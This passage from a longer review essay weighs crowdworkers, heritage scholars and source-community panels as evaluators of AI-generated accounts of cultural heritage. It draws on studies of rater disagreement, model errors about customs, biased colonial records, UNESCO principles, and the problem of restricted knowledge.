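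Nayak and colleagues think that such comments together show more fully what is wrong. This holds for the Zulu ceremony. The other two cases are more worrying because some of the complaints are probably mistaken. Brazil has a large population of Japanese descent, and some Sikh women and girls do wear turbans, so a rater who fails the picture because of the turban has marked a real variation as an error.

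Sikhs make up less than 2% of India's population. If the raters mirrored the country, a group of three would include a Sikh only about 5% of the time. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a culture can overlook minorities. *CulturalFrames* also had no independent answer key, so it can't show how often the raters were right.

On pictures that more than one age group had rated, scores also differed by age, averaging 0.68 among people aged 45 and over and 0.75 among those aged 18 to 24. The gap was much wider in Chile, at 0.45 against 0.77, but the Chilean raters were 31 on average, so the older group was probably tiny. This is a particular problem for heritage because the people who know most about a rite are often old and unlikely to do tasks on Prolific.

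*Back to the Communities* (2025) found similar splits in small national groups. The only woman in its Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, called certain images demeaning when others in the group did not. We can't tell from one person whether this was due to her sex, where she lived or her own taste. But a recruiter who hired just one Nigerian rater could have got either answer.

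### Insiders and outsiders looking at the same thing

If living in a region helps, people there should judge its images differently from people elsewhere. Hall, Bell and colleagues tested this with more than 65,000 annotations in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024). One rater in Africa, one in Europe and one in Southeast Asia judged each item. The pictures showed six ordinary things, such as cars, cooking pots and storefronts. Some were real photographs, and the rest came from two older image generators.

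Raters were more likely than outsiders to recognize real photographs from their own region as typical of it. Results for generated images were mixed, but outsiders more often accepted stereotypes, taking simple cooking pots as typical of Southeast Asia and rural scenes with poor infrastructure as typical of Africa. One rater in Europe explained that the "houses were not developed" in the African pictures.

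Some raters had looked things up, and one mentioned searching for a photo with "Google picture." Hall and colleagues warn that this can introduce the web's biases. An outsider who checks a stereotype against the web may find the same stereotype there.

Agreement among outsiders is weak evidence that they are right. In *SoS* (2026), three annotators with uneven knowledge of the cultures matched images to cultures with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.551), which could reflect either correct judgments or shared clichés.

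Insiders weren't a uniform group either. Hall and colleagues found that some disagreed about whether real photographs from their own region showed cooking pots. Africa is also a very large region, so being from there is a broad criterion for counting as an insider.

*Jury Duty*, a more recent study by Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), asked five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, about 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Both groups could tell the American images from the Chinese ones, but the correlation between their ratings on evaluative questions was −0.12, so one group's ratings barely predicted the other's. For example, convenience-store food suggests low quality in the United States but fresh, reliable meals in China.

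Lee and colleagues chose many of the images because they expected the groups to disagree, so the figure overstates how far apart Americans and Chinese would be on ordinary outputs. Even so, the two groups agreed on 266 images, which both clearly approved of or both clearly disapproved of. The questions were matters of opinion, so neither group was wrong. But raters within each group agreed well with one another (alpha was 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese), so a developer who had hired only one group would have seen consistent ratings and had no reason to suspect a problem.

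Two other comparisons are harder to interpret. *DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar) had three Nigerian and three Indian volunteers relabel 1,095 chatbot exchanges as safe or unsafe. All six agreed with one another and with the original Western label on only 32.6% of the exchanges. However, classifiers had supplied the original labels for about half of the exchanges, so some of the disagreement is between people and software. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) used 60 crowdworkers from 12 countries to judge AI behaviour. Majorities in different countries gave opposite answers to four of 11 questions, but the researchers had adapted the scenarios to each country, so the raters weren't all reading the same text.

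None of these studies could determine who was correct. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) could, because it compared raters' guesses with the emotions that the writers reported. Raters from the writer's own group did better than outsiders, but the difference between individual raters was slight. Judging the emotions in a post is also very different from judging an account of a ritual. A closer test, which none of the studies above ran, would give accounts of a single rite, some with a false detail added, to people from the town, people from elsewhere in the country and foreigners, and compare how many of the false details each group catches.

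### What crowdworkers do well

Crowdworkers are numerous and quick to recruit, which allows some comparisons that a few specialists could not make. With 390 raters for *CulturalFrames*, Nayak and colleagues found that raters in Japan and Iran complained mostly about implied elements, such as missing rituals or the wrong clothes, while about two thirds of the comments from Canada, Germany, Poland and Brazil concerned stated elements.

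Crowdworkers are also good at catching language errors, so an elder who knows a rite well shouldn't have to spend her time fixing grammar. For *Global MMLU* (2025), by Singh, Romanou and colleagues, professional and volunteer annotators made 7,565 edits to machine translations of a well-known set of exam questions.

Language errors can lead raters to overlook other problems, though. *JuICE* (2026), a study of errors in model answers from several countries, found that language errors made up a much larger share of the errors marked in local-language answers than in English ones, especially in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. The models may write worse Bengali than English, but clumsy sentences may also distract raters from false claims about customs. It would be sensible to have raters check language and content separately.

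Crowdworkers can also help decide which answers need a specialist, because they can often see that a question depends on local knowledge without having that knowledge themselves. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators go through 2,850 of the original English questions and mark those that required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. The annotators marked 28%, including every question on world religions.

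Crowdworkers can also report how an answer strikes an ordinary reader, which a scholar may find hard to imagine. Asking for comments as well as scores helps, because comments can reveal problems that the scores don't reflect. In *Back to the Communities*, Irish participants reported fairly positive feelings about pictures of Irish families, but their comments described "microaggressions," including the alcoholic drinks in many of the pictures.

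Crowdworkers also know the customs they live with. Raters in *CulturalFrames* noticed that worshippers in a picture of a Hindu temple were wearing shoes, and that a Chinese New Year picture had steamed buns instead of dumplings. One of the raters who rejected the Laba porridge explained that it needs at least eight ingredients. Polish raters pointed out that the Marzanna doll was missing from a picture meant to show children floating it down a river to end the winter. Ordinary Poles can judge a picture of this folk ritual because schoolchildren in Poland still make the doll every March.

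## What can domain scholars judge, and where does scholarship mislead them?

Scholars have an advantage wherever the answer lies in old texts, excavations or comparisons with other regions. Anyone who went to primary school in Poland can see that the Marzanna doll is missing from a picture, but far fewer people could say how old the custom is, because the evidence is in what fifteenth-century churchmen wrote when they tried to stop it.

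### Eight kinds of fault

Bu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage*, had heritage scholars judge model answers. The scholars picked sets of keywords, such as Māori human remains, repatriation and ethics. ChatGPT turned these into questions, which the scholars edited into a final set of 1,066. Five small open models from 2023 and 2024 answered each question ten times, in no more than 70 words. GPT-4o then labelled the answers, using a few human-labelled examples. Its high-confidence labels covered roughly 30% of the answers. The scholars checked a random sample of those and labelled the other 70% themselves.

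Over 65% of the answers had at least one fault. Bu and colleagues call the faults "cultural value misalignments," though many are ordinary mistakes of fact. There are eight types, and one answer can have several. The percentages below are averages across the five models for two of the study's 17 topics, tangible and intangible heritage.

| Type of fault | The paper's example | Tangible | Intangible |
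|---|---|---|---|
| Detail inaccuracy | Six stages of Chinese bronzes, where specialists count three or eight | 14% | 29% |
| Cultural misunderstanding | The cross on old Kongo pottery as a sign for heaven and earth | 23% | 6% |
| Knowledge gap | No answer on how Republican China protected its heritage | 7% | 19% |
| Premature certainty | Okinoshima island as a Paleolithic site, on inconclusive evidence | 6% | 12% |
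| Cultural reductionism | Song and Ming statues of Buddhist saints summed up as "spirituality" versus "humanity" | 16% | 4% |
| Historical bias | Benin Bronzes that a US museum "purchased," with the looting played down | 19% | 1% |
| Selective narration | Only one side of the argument over removing a Confederate statue | 15% | 0% |
| Contextual irrelevance | A generic answer on why planners treated two ancient capitals differently | 17% | 8% |
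| Any fault | | 74% | 62% |

Premature certainty is hard to catch without specialist knowledge. Bu and colleagues give a second example, from Erlitou, a Bronze Age site in central China. One model definitively linked the site to the Xia, the dynasty that later Chinese histories place before the Shang. Some archaeologists assign Erlitou to the late Xia, but others to the early Shang. A crowdworker who searched the web would find plenty of pages that call Erlitou a Xia capital, and would pass the answer. A specialist would know that nobody has found writing at the site that names a dynasty.

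The developer's choice of specialist also matters. Most archaeologists in China accept some link between Erlitou and the Xia, while many abroad are more doubtful. A panel from one country could easily mistake the majority view there for a consensus across the field.

Scholars can also recognize when a factually correct answer is misleading. If an AI says that an American museum purchased its Benin Bronzes, a fact-checker may accept the answer because the museum may have bought them from a dealer. A historian knows that British troops had earlier looted the bronzes from the Kingdom of Benin, in 1897, and can see that the answer leaves this out.

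The Kongo cross is less clear-cut. Bu and colleagues faulted the model because, in their source, the cross stands for the cycle of life and reincarnation, a well-known scholarly reading. But the kings of Kongo adopted Christianity in the late fifteenth century, and the art historian Cécile Fromont has described Kongo crosses that combined Christian and older local meanings. The model was probably still wrong, but an answer key with a single meaning comes close to what Bu and colleagues call premature certainty.

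### What the 65% is worth

One professional judged the answers on a topic, another judged them again independently, and the group discussed any disagreement until it settled on a label. This is a careful procedure, but Bu and colleagues don't report how often the two judgments agreed. The 65% is fairly solid if they differed on one answer in twenty, but if they differed on half, it depends heavily on who was persuasive in the discussion. The paper also gives the number of professionals as 17 in one place and 13 in another.

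Judges can show only modest agreement on this kind of question. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), a study of historical revisionism in model answers, five people independently labelled 30 responses. Their agreement was 0.56 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but more reliable when one label is much more common than the rest. Judges seem unlikely to find "cultural reductionism" much easier to agree on.

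The word limit is a bigger problem. Across all 17 topics, the most common fault was contextual irrelevance, which in practice means vagueness. The question about the ancient capitals was why the Han city of Chang'an has full protection while modern buildings stand on part of the Tang city. A good answer would cover official recognition, tourism and urban planning, which is a lot to fit into 70 words. The categories of reductionism, historical bias and selective narration also count omissions as faults. Bu and colleagues report no comparison with longer answers, so the share of these faults caused by the limit is unknown.

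The choice of models probably made the problem worse. The paper links to the base versions of all five, which were trained to continue text but not to answer questions. If Bu and colleagues used those versions, the vague answers are unsurprising, and the rates are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

The result is more reliable for folklore and customs, because only 8% of those answers were vague. Even an evaluator who excused every fault of the last four types, which mostly concern omissions, would still fail at least 48% of those answers. The share of answers with a fault ranged from 46% for Mistral's model to 90% for Meta's.

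It is much harder to say how many of these faults were inventions, because "knowledge gap" covers both made-up answers and answers stating that the model lacks the information. The paper's own example is of the second kind. For heritage, the two should be at opposite ends of the scale. Bu and colleagues also based their judgments on what most of the ten answers to a question had in common. This could hide invented names, which tend to change from one attempt to the next, as Chelombitko and colleagues found with mythology.

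Judging some of the eight types also requires more than scholarship. The answer about the Confederate statue described its removal as a step toward racial justice and left out people who regard the statue as part of Southern heritage. A historian can confirm that people hold this view, but whether a 70-word answer should include it is a political judgement that heritage scholars have no special right to make. None of the types covers restricted knowledge, which a source community might well put first on its own list of faults.

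### Professors, students and a famous novel

Scholars also disagree with each other for reasons that have little to do with who knows more. *Dream of the Red Chamber* is an eighteenth-century Chinese novel full of customs, sayings and household objects. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) compares eight language models' Japanese translations of 500 passages from the novel with Itō Sōhei's published translation.

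Eight of the 16 raters were Chinese and eight were Japanese, and each group had four graduate students and four professors. All of them had studied the other country's literature or culture, so even the students were not ordinary readers. They scored each translation from 1 to 5 without being told who or what had produced it. The published translation averaged 4.27 overall, and the models averaged 3.64. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest among the models, at 3.89.

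Students gave higher scores than professors from the same country. Interviews afterwards showed that students accepted ambiguous expressions more readily, while professors were stricter about whether a translation was adequate. Japanese raters scored accuracy and fluency slightly more strictly than Chinese raters, as one might expect of people reading their own language. Neither country's raters were consistently stricter on cultural appropriateness. Chinese raters cared more about faithfulness to the original culture, and Japanese raters cared more about whether an expression suited Japanese readers.

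The professors and students differed most on readability, which only the Japanese raters scored. The professors gave the published translation an average of 4.52, and the students gave it 3.70, less than they gave some of the models. The professors wanted a style that suited an old novel, even if it slowed the reader down, while the students wanted to understand each sentence the first time.

One passage calls a person a *xiang bobo*, literally a fragrant steamed bun, meaning someone everybody wants. Itō kept the bun and explained it in brackets. GPT-4.1 used an ordinary Japanese idiom for being in great demand, which reads easily but drops the image. The professors are probably right for a museum's edition of the novel, while the students may be right for a caption that schoolchildren will read. A developer who collects scores only from professors will train a model to write for the museum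 edition, perhaps without noticing the choice.

These differences rest on very few raters. Each rater scored a quarter of the passages, so each translation got only one score from each group, and one unusually strict professor could shift a group's average. Wang and Di say that pilot tests confirmed agreement within groups, but they give no coefficient. Anonymity was also weak, because the students had helped to select the passages from the bilingual edition, and many professors of the subject would have recognised Itō by his bracketed notes. The professors' 4.52 may partly reflect respect for Itō.

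The four groups ranked the eight models in much the same order, and the Japanese professors' ranking was closest to the overall one. Wang and Di's choice of evaluators therefore mattered less for choosing between models than for deciding what a good translation should look like.

In *From annotation to reasoning*, Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) suggest a way to use scholars who disagree, which is to separate whether they agree with an interpretation from whether they think it is well argued. In their example, a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, an old woman arrives in Copenhagen as if in the "new Jerusalem." One scholar may read this as a hint of her approaching death and another as gentle comedy, yet both could reject a third reading that contradicts the text.

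Hershcovich and colleagues propose that each scholar make three separate judgements: whether the answer contains definite errors, such as invented evidence; how well the evidence supports the interpretation; and how plausible the interpretation is. The first should produce the most agreement and the last the least. For example, scholars who disagree about whether Erlitou was Xia or Shang could still both mark the model down for ignoring the dispute. Hershcovich and colleagues say that researchers still need to test how reliable such judgements are.

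### Dating a Neanderthal

Expert opinion changes over time, and models learn from old opinions as well as new ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past* (2025), Magnani and Clindaniel asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for 200 descriptions of a day in the life of a Neanderthal and OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, for 400 pictures. Half the prompts asked for expert knowledge.

Magnani and Clindaniel used software to estimate the age of the ideas in the outputs. A model called an encoder turned texts and pictures into lists of numbers, giving similar items similar lists. They used it to compare each output with 2,063 abstracts of scholarly work on Neanderthals from 1923 to 2023, then averaged the 20 years whose abstracts were closest. The averages fell in the early 1960s for the texts and in the late 1980s and early 1990s for the pictures.

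These dates are weaker evidence than they seem. The 20 years came from about 80 that had abstracts, and 20 picked at random would usually average somewhere in the 1970s or early 1980s. The average for the texts is earlier than that, but not by much, and the average for the pictures is later. Most of the abstracts are recent, so some early years probably have only a few, and those years could come out closest by chance. A short story about a family waking up in a cave also doesn't much resemble an abstract from any decade.

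The specialists' own reading is better evidence, although it focused on the few outputs most typical of each set. The figures in the pictures stooped, and they had too much body hair and brow ridges too extreme for any known Neanderthal. Most were muscular men, with women and children largely missing. Some pictures included ladders, thatched roofs, glass and metal. A crowdworker could have spotted the glass, but only someone who knows the fossils would notice that a brow ridge is outside the fossil range.

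The texts had fewer obvious mistakes. The Neanderthals in them kept fires going but never lit one, and used only stone, wood and hide. Archaeologists have found evidence that real Neanderthals also used bone tools and plant fibres. A lay reader would be unlikely to notice these omissions in a one-paragraph story.

Both models are old now. The project began in 2023, and Magnani said that repeating it today might give different results, according to SciTechDaily.

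Experts once thought that Neanderthals stooped. In the years before the First World War, the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule reconstructed one with bent knees and a head that jutted forward. In 1957 William Straus and A. J. E. Cave re-examined the skeleton and pointed out that the man had suffered from severe arthritis. By then, museum dioramas in New York and Chicago had shown the public hunched figures for decades. A leading expert of 1920 would have approved the posture DALL-E depicts, and some expert today is presumably approving a mistake that will be just as obvious to later scholars. An evaluation should therefore record when the scholar judged the answer and which works she relied on, so that a later scholar can tell which judgments are out of date.

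### Outside the specialism

Bu and colleagues divided the work among their professionals by topic, so whoever judged intangible heritage had to assess customs from anywhere in the world, and nobody has specialist knowledge of all of them.

Scholars working outside their specialty can read too much into a failed search. Suppose a doubtful custom has an even chance of being real. If it is real, a specialist who knows the ethnographies and the theses might have a 70% chance of finding a record of it. When she finds nothing, the chance that the custom is real drops to 23%. A scholar from a neighbouring field might have only a 20% chance of finding the record, so her failed search should lower the chance that the custom is real only to 44%. If she trusts her search as much as the specialist does, she will reject too many real customs, and other people will believe her because she is a professor.

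A scholar outside her field is still better equipped than a crowdworker. She can tell a field report from a tourist brochure, and she will notice when five articles all copy the same earlier one. She therefore judges sources well but is unreliable on customs. It would help if her evaluation form had a "not my area" box that she could tick without losing pay.

### What the old books rest on

A specialist who knows all the published work on a culture may still be relying on the accounts of very few of its people. In 1946 the French anthropologist Marcel Griaule spent about a month talking with Ogotemmêli, an elder of the Dogon people of Mali. The book he published from these conversations in 1948 describes an elaborate account of the world's creation, and readers took it for what the Dogon believe. The Dutch anthropologist Walter van Beek later did long fieldwork among the Dogon and reported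 in a 1991 article that he could find no trace of these beliefs among the people he knew.

Griaule's defenders, including his daughter, the anthropologist Geneviève Calame-Griaule, replied that van Beek had not gained access to the deeper knowledge or had dismissed it too quickly. Such disputes are very hard to settle when knowledge is restricted, because an elder who is keeping a secret may give the same answer as one who has never heard of it.

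A model that repeats Griaule's account of Dogon belief will probably pass a scholar's check against the literature. But the account has only one well-documented source, from one place, in 1946, so "the Dogon believe" is too broad and "Ogotemmêli told Griaule" is about right.

Fieldworkers also miss what their informants don't do themselves. Bronisław Malinowski's books on the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, are among the most admired in anthropology. When Annette Weiner worked there in the 1970s, she found women exchanging large quantities of banana-leaf bundles and skirts at mortuary ceremonies. Malinowski had paid little attention to this form of wealth. A scholar who relied on his books might have marked a correct AI answer about it as made up.

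Other records come from governments that wanted to rule the people they described. The British Colonial Office sent Northcote Thomas to southern Nigeria as a government anthropologist in 1909, and he published several volumes on the Igbo. After Igbo and neighbouring women rose against colonial taxes and chiefs in 1929, district officers wrote reports on local customs to help reorganize the administration. Elders who talked to these officers knew their answers could affect who became chief.

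This complicates the earlier advice to prefer records from before late 2022. A 1932 report can't have copied a chatbot's answer, but it may contain an official's misunderstanding or a family's claim to office, as Ranger warned about colonial "customary law." Such records are still very useful when read with care. Thomas also made photographs and sound recordings, so people from the same towns can now check some of what he wrote. A custom that a 1932 report mentions in passing, with nothing at stake, is more believable than one that decided a land case.

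Some accurate records should also never have been published. In 1940 Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia told the anthropologist Charles Mountford about secret ceremonies, which he described in his 1976 book *Nomads of the Australian Desert*. Members of the community went to court because women, children and uninitiated men could now read about them, and a judge stopped the book's sale in the Northern Territory. If a model described these ceremonies today, a scholar with access to the book could confirm each detail but would be the wrong person to approve the answer.

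### Who decides what counts as heritage

In *Uses of Heritage* (2006), Laurajane Smith, a heritage scholar with a background in archaeology, argues that professionals in Western countries have developed an "authorized heritage discourse," a shared way of talking that defines heritage before anyone else has a say. On her account, these professionals favour things that are old, grand, beautiful and important to the nation. They treat value as a property of the object that experts are trained to recognize, while everyone else's role is to visit and be educated.

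Smith opens with a project to record heritage sites with Waanyi women in northern Queensland. The women spent much of the time fishing. Smith came to see that being at the place, catching fish and telling stories there kept the heritage alive, while a site record would have captured only a location. In her view, heritage is something people do, and places and objects help them do it.

Bu and colleagues' question set fits her description rather well. They built it on UNESCO and ICOMOS frameworks, and about 70% of the questions concern how to conserve, manage or use heritage. The reported percentages imply that only about 69 of the 1,066 questions deal with intangible heritage. A panel of storytellers would probably have written a different test. The scholars therefore influenced the 65% through their choice of questions as well as their judgments of the answers.

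John Pendlebury, who studies conservation planning in England, accepts Smith's view that an authorized discourse exists there but says it changes as officials adapt their idea of heritage to new political demands. Joar Skrede and Herdis Hølleland object to her claim that there is really no such thing as heritage, only what people make of it. They think this gives too little weight to the physical things, which can rot or collapse whatever anyone says about them. Another critic, the anthropologist Christoph Brumann, has warned against reflexive disbelief, in which researchers set out to debunk heritage and stop listening to people who sincerely care about it.

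The 2003 convention is also a partial answer, since it defines intangible heritage by what communities recognize as their heritage. But governments submit the nominations, and a body of experts and accredited organizations evaluates them, so professionals still have considerable influence over what gets listed.

Smith's argument is strongest on how heritage is selected and valued. It is much weaker against a scholar's finding that a bronze dates from the eleventh century BCE, or that a museum's "purchase" followed a looting. Communities often need such findings when they ask for objects back.

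The question about Māori human remains needs both kinds of judgement. Bu and colleagues filed it under tangible heritage, which they describe as artifacts such as historical buildings, monuments and artworks. A curator can establish when a museum acquired the remains, from whom, and whether a model has the dates right. Many Māori would say that the remains are ancestors, and the curator's training doesn't entitle her to call them artifacts.

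## What can source-community panels judge, and who speaks for the community?

A community panel may have the knowledge to judge AI outputs as well as the right to, because its members live with the customs in question. Māori reviewers, for example, could object to the word "artifacts" without consulting the museum's records. Researchers have only recently begun to test what such panels can detect, mostly using stories and pictures of everyday life.

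### Nineteen readers and 199 stories

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, recruited 19 people from five African communities: Hausa in northern Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa, and Xichangana speakers in Mozambique. They all identified with their community, had lived in its region and regularly used its language. They joined through local contacts rather than a crowdwork platform.

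Seven language models, from GPT-4.1 down to small open ones, wrote 199 stories about daily life with type 2 diabetes, in Portuguese for the Mozambican readers and in English for everyone else. Each story followed an invented person through four short paragraphs, with a picture for each paragraph. Stories about managing blood sugar include plenty of food, family and manners, but the models had little reason to mention heritage proper, such as a shrine or an old tale.

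The readers had a one-hour introduction, spent a week on 20 practice stories and met to discuss examples. Then each worked alone through about 40 stories set in their own community. They highlighted words and parts of pictures that influenced them, labeled each highlight as fitting the community or not, and scored the whole story from 0 to 100. They made 18,805 highlights, about 25 each time someone read a story.

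Each community then held three online discussions of about two hours each, 15 in all. One covered stories the readers had broadly agreed on, and another covered stories they had differed on. In the last, they picked the strongest and weakest stories. Ochieng and colleagues used the discussions to identify eight ways the stories went wrong.

| What went wrong | What the readers found |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, in stories about Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa people |
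| Hallucination | *Umxhentso*, a Xhosa dance, described as something to eat |
| Forced insertion | A Kikuyu name "thrown in" to a story that otherwise belonged to other cultures |
| Norm violation | A patient who wears a hat to a hospital appointment, which is disrespectful in Mozambique |
| Register conflation | Fluent Portuguese with Brazilian grammar in a story set in Mozambique |
| Cross-modal inconsistency | A picture whose setting, people or customs conflict with the text |
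| Stereotyping | The same narrow visual clichés again and again |
| Omission | Nothing obviously wrong, but a story that "anybody from any culture could narrate" |

A crowdworker with a search engine could have caught the mistake of describing a dance as something edible. The mistake about the hat is harder to catch, and a Brazilian rater might have given the Portuguese full marks. An omission gives a rater nothing to look up. These last three are thick errors, and they are the best argument for asking people who live in the place.

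The study's readers marked 14% of their highlighted passages and 26% of their highlighted picture regions as not fitting the community. The study has no count of how often each problem occurred, so it can't show how common inventions were.

### Agreeing that a story is wrong, but not where

Ochieng and colleagues measured agreement on the overall scores with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.81 for the Hausa readers, between 0.60 and 0.63 for the Luo, AmaXhosa and Kikuyu readers, and 0.33 for the Xichangana readers. Despite the low correlation, the four Xichangana readers, who were Mozambican, agreed that their stories were bad, giving them an average of only 24.5 out of 100 with little variation. They disagreed on which stories were worse. LLM judges scored the same stories 35 to 45 points higher.

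Readers agreed less on particular passages. For passages that fitted the community, the average F1 between pairs of readers ranged from 0.36 to 0.47 across communities. F1 measures the overlap between two sets of highlights, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets.

Those figures leave out the faults, and readers seldom marked the same ones. Readers marked 937 different passages as not fitting, but only 19% of these were marked by more than one reader. For picture regions, the share was 14%. The two AmaXhosa readers marked 191 passages between them, and both marked only six. If one of them objected to a passage, the chance that the other had also objected was about 6%.

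Some of this may be fatigue, since a reader who has marked three faults in a paragraph may not bother with a fourth. The count also required identical wording, so "sadza" and "a bowl of sadza" would count as two passages. But a looser count that accepted partial overlaps when readers chose the same category was no higher, at 17%.

Some objections may also have been one person's taste. The study had no answer key, so there is no way to tell whether an objection raised by only one reader identified a real fault. Discarding lone objections would be a mistake when evaluating heritage, because only one person on a panel may know the custom. It would be better to put each objection to the other members and record whether they then recognize the problem.

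The panels had two to six members, and nobody was over 44. The Hausa and AmaXhosa panels were all women, and both AmaXhosa readers were in their late twenties. They were well placed to judge a story about breakfast, but a developer would want some older people, and probably some men, to judge one about a funeral rite.

### One reader per story

*TALES* covered many more people and places, with less discussion. Its 108 annotators came from 71 cities, towns and villages in India and were native speakers of the local languages. The researchers chose them for their lived experience and called them experts for that reason. Each annotator read five stories set in their own area, some in English and some in their own language. The stories were written by six models from 2024 and 2025. Several prompts were close to heritage, such as one about a tourist who joins in a family's unfamiliar traditions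 and one about a teenager who studies a local legendary hero.

The annotators found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the 540 stories, and an average of 5.4 per story, or about one in every five sentences. These totals include spelling and grammar errors and gaps in logic. In English, the most common type was "cultural inaccuracy," a false description of an object, tradition or belief, which averaged 0.8 per story.

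In the Indian languages with the least online text, stories had four times as many misrepresentations as in English, mainly because the language was poor. Yet cultural inaccuracies fell to 0.4 per story, probably because these stories mentioned fewer local things. Meta's Llama 3.3 likewise had the fewest misrepresentations of the six models, at 3.5 per story, but also the fewest references to local food, dress, places and so on, at 46 per story. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 87 such references per story, with only slightly more misrepresentations. A developer who only counts errors will favour the bland stories that Ochieng's readers complained about.

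Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more misrepresentation each than stories set in cities of over a million. A national pool of crowdworkers is least likely to include someone from these smaller places.

Apparently only one person read each story, so *TALES* can't show how often a second local would have agreed. The researchers had developed their categories with 24 other people, mostly in their twenties, from an Indian academic institution. Some of their comments are hard to dispute. One was that only the bride and groom wear a *mundavalya*, a piece of Maharashtrian wedding jewellery, so a guest wouldn't wear one. Another was that a story called an aunt *phuphaji*, which means an uncle.

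Other comments are easier to dispute. One participant listed a camel ride into the desert beyond Jodhpur as a factual error because there is no desert at the city's edge. Guidebooks call Jodhpur the gateway to the Thar Desert, so whether the model made an error depends on how far "beyond" extends. Another participant said that Kashi Yatra, in which a groom pretends to renounce the world, "is not a ritual in our culture," but many Tamil Brahmin families hold it at weddings. "Our culture" could mean a town, a religion or a caste, and the model's answer may be right for only some of these.

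The researchers later turned the annotations into quiz questions and had pairs of people check some of them. The pairs agreed 82% of the time on whether the given answer was correct, but only 68.5% of the time on whether the question had just one answer. Apparently, local people can find it harder to judge whether their custom is the only one than to describe it.

### "There's a vibe"

A panel can also tell whether an accurate picture gives the wrong impression. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) takes the word "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Describing a wink as an eyelid closing is thin, while describing it as a signal to a friend is thick. Likewise, a thin evaluation checks whether the visible details are right, and a thick one examines what they mean to people who live in the place shown.

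The study used pictures, not text. In Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, 37 people wrote prompts about their own cultures, judged the resulting images alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. Qadri and colleagues sorted their comments into five dimensions:

- **Incorrectness:** the Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka had the wrong shape.
- **Missingness:** there were no beaches in pictures of an island.
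- **Specificity:** saris looked like "mainstream India" instead of belonging to one region.
- **Coherence:** people were boating at a Sikh gurdwara, where nobody would do that.
- **Connotation:** every Pakistani man had a beard, which matched a Western stereotype.

Only the tower has an original that an outsider could easily compare with the picture. For text, connotation matters at least as much as factual accuracy, because an account of the kola nut can describe every lobe correctly and still make the prayer sound like entertainment.

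Participants often couldn't explain what was wrong and said things like "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy." A feeling like this may come from decades of local knowledge, but it could also be prejudice, and an outsider has no good way to tell which. Discussion can bring out the reasons. One Sri Lankan participant said that five people would each point out different things in the same image, and that everyone would have a keener eye the next time.

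Local knowledge is also specific to a time and place. One Indian participant said that women in Punjabi villages no longer cover their heads, although the participant's mother and grandmother did. A scholar who relied on older books could easily miss such a change, but one person can't vouch for every village in Punjab.

### What the UNESCO texts give a community

A source-community panel may have a right to be consulted even if it makes mistakes. The preamble to UNESCO's convention on intangible heritage (2003) recognizes that communities, "in particular indigenous communities," play an important role in producing, maintaining and recreating that heritage.

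Article 2 defines that heritage by what communities recognize, so a panel's answer can settle some questions, such as whether a custom qualifies, but not others, such as how old the custom is. If the people who practise a custom don't regard it as their heritage, it falls outside the definition, even if a folklorist disagrees.

Article 15 also asks states to involve communities actively in managing their heritage. When millions of people read a chatbot's description of a rite, checking that description is arguably part of managing the heritage, although the drafters were almost certainly not thinking of chatbots in 2003.

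The 2015 ethical principles in UNESCO's *Basic Texts* (2018) give communities the "primary role" in safeguarding their own heritage and make outsiders' dealings with a community depend on its free, prior, sustained and informed consent. But under another of the principles, authenticity and exclusivity should not be obstacles to safeguarding, which counts against a panel that rejects a neighbouring village's version as inauthentic.

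The system's main weakness is that governments control the nominations. Each nomination needs the community's consent, but the government prepares the file that documents that consent. In 2010 UNESCO listed the meshrep, a Uyghur gathering with music, dancing and mock trials, after China nominated it. The ethnomusicologist Rachel Harris has described how officials later promoted organized meshreps as part of a campaign against religious extremism. A developer who relied on the official file, or on a group that the government recommended, could mistake the state's account of Uyghur culture for one given by Uyghurs themselves.

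The convention also never defines "community," so it doesn't specify whom to invite. Some Indigenous frameworks start instead with who holds authority. Open Canada's *Canada Wants Sovereign AI. But Sovereign for Whom?* describes the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). They cover who has authority over information as well as whether it was collected ethically. Each First Nation applies them according to its own protocols, so a panel from one could not approve an account of another's ceremony.

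Permission from one person may not be enough either. Obara (2026) notes in *Chadian environmental activist Hindou Oumarou* that communities often hold cultural knowledge collectively, while data protection law mostly deals with individuals. An elder can sign a consent form for his own interview, but the clan's rules determine whether he can sign for a story that belongs to the whole clan.

### When a panel won't answer

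Some communities allow only certain people to tell a story or hear about a rite. The lawyer Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam woman, warns in NITV's *How will AI affect Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander culture?* (2024) that AI can be wrong about who has permission to tell or illustrate sacred stories.

A panel may refuse to answer if a developer asks what is wrong with a model's account of a secret initiation rite. Saying that the account is correct would confirm the secret, and correcting any errors would give the developer the information that the model lacked.

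Even a refusal can give the secret away. Let *q* be the chance, before anyone asks, that a detail is true. Suppose the panel always refuses to comment on true details and also refuses for a share *f* of false ones. After a refusal, the chance that the detail is true is

*q* / (*q* + *f*(1 − *q*))

Suppose a detail has a 30% chance of being true (*q* = 0.3) and the panel always refuses to comment on true details. If it corrects every false detail (*f* = 0), a refusal proves that the detail is true. If it refuses to comment on half the false ones, a refusal raises the chance to 46%. The chance stays at 30% only if the panel refuses every time, much as governments do when they "neither confirm nor deny" a report.

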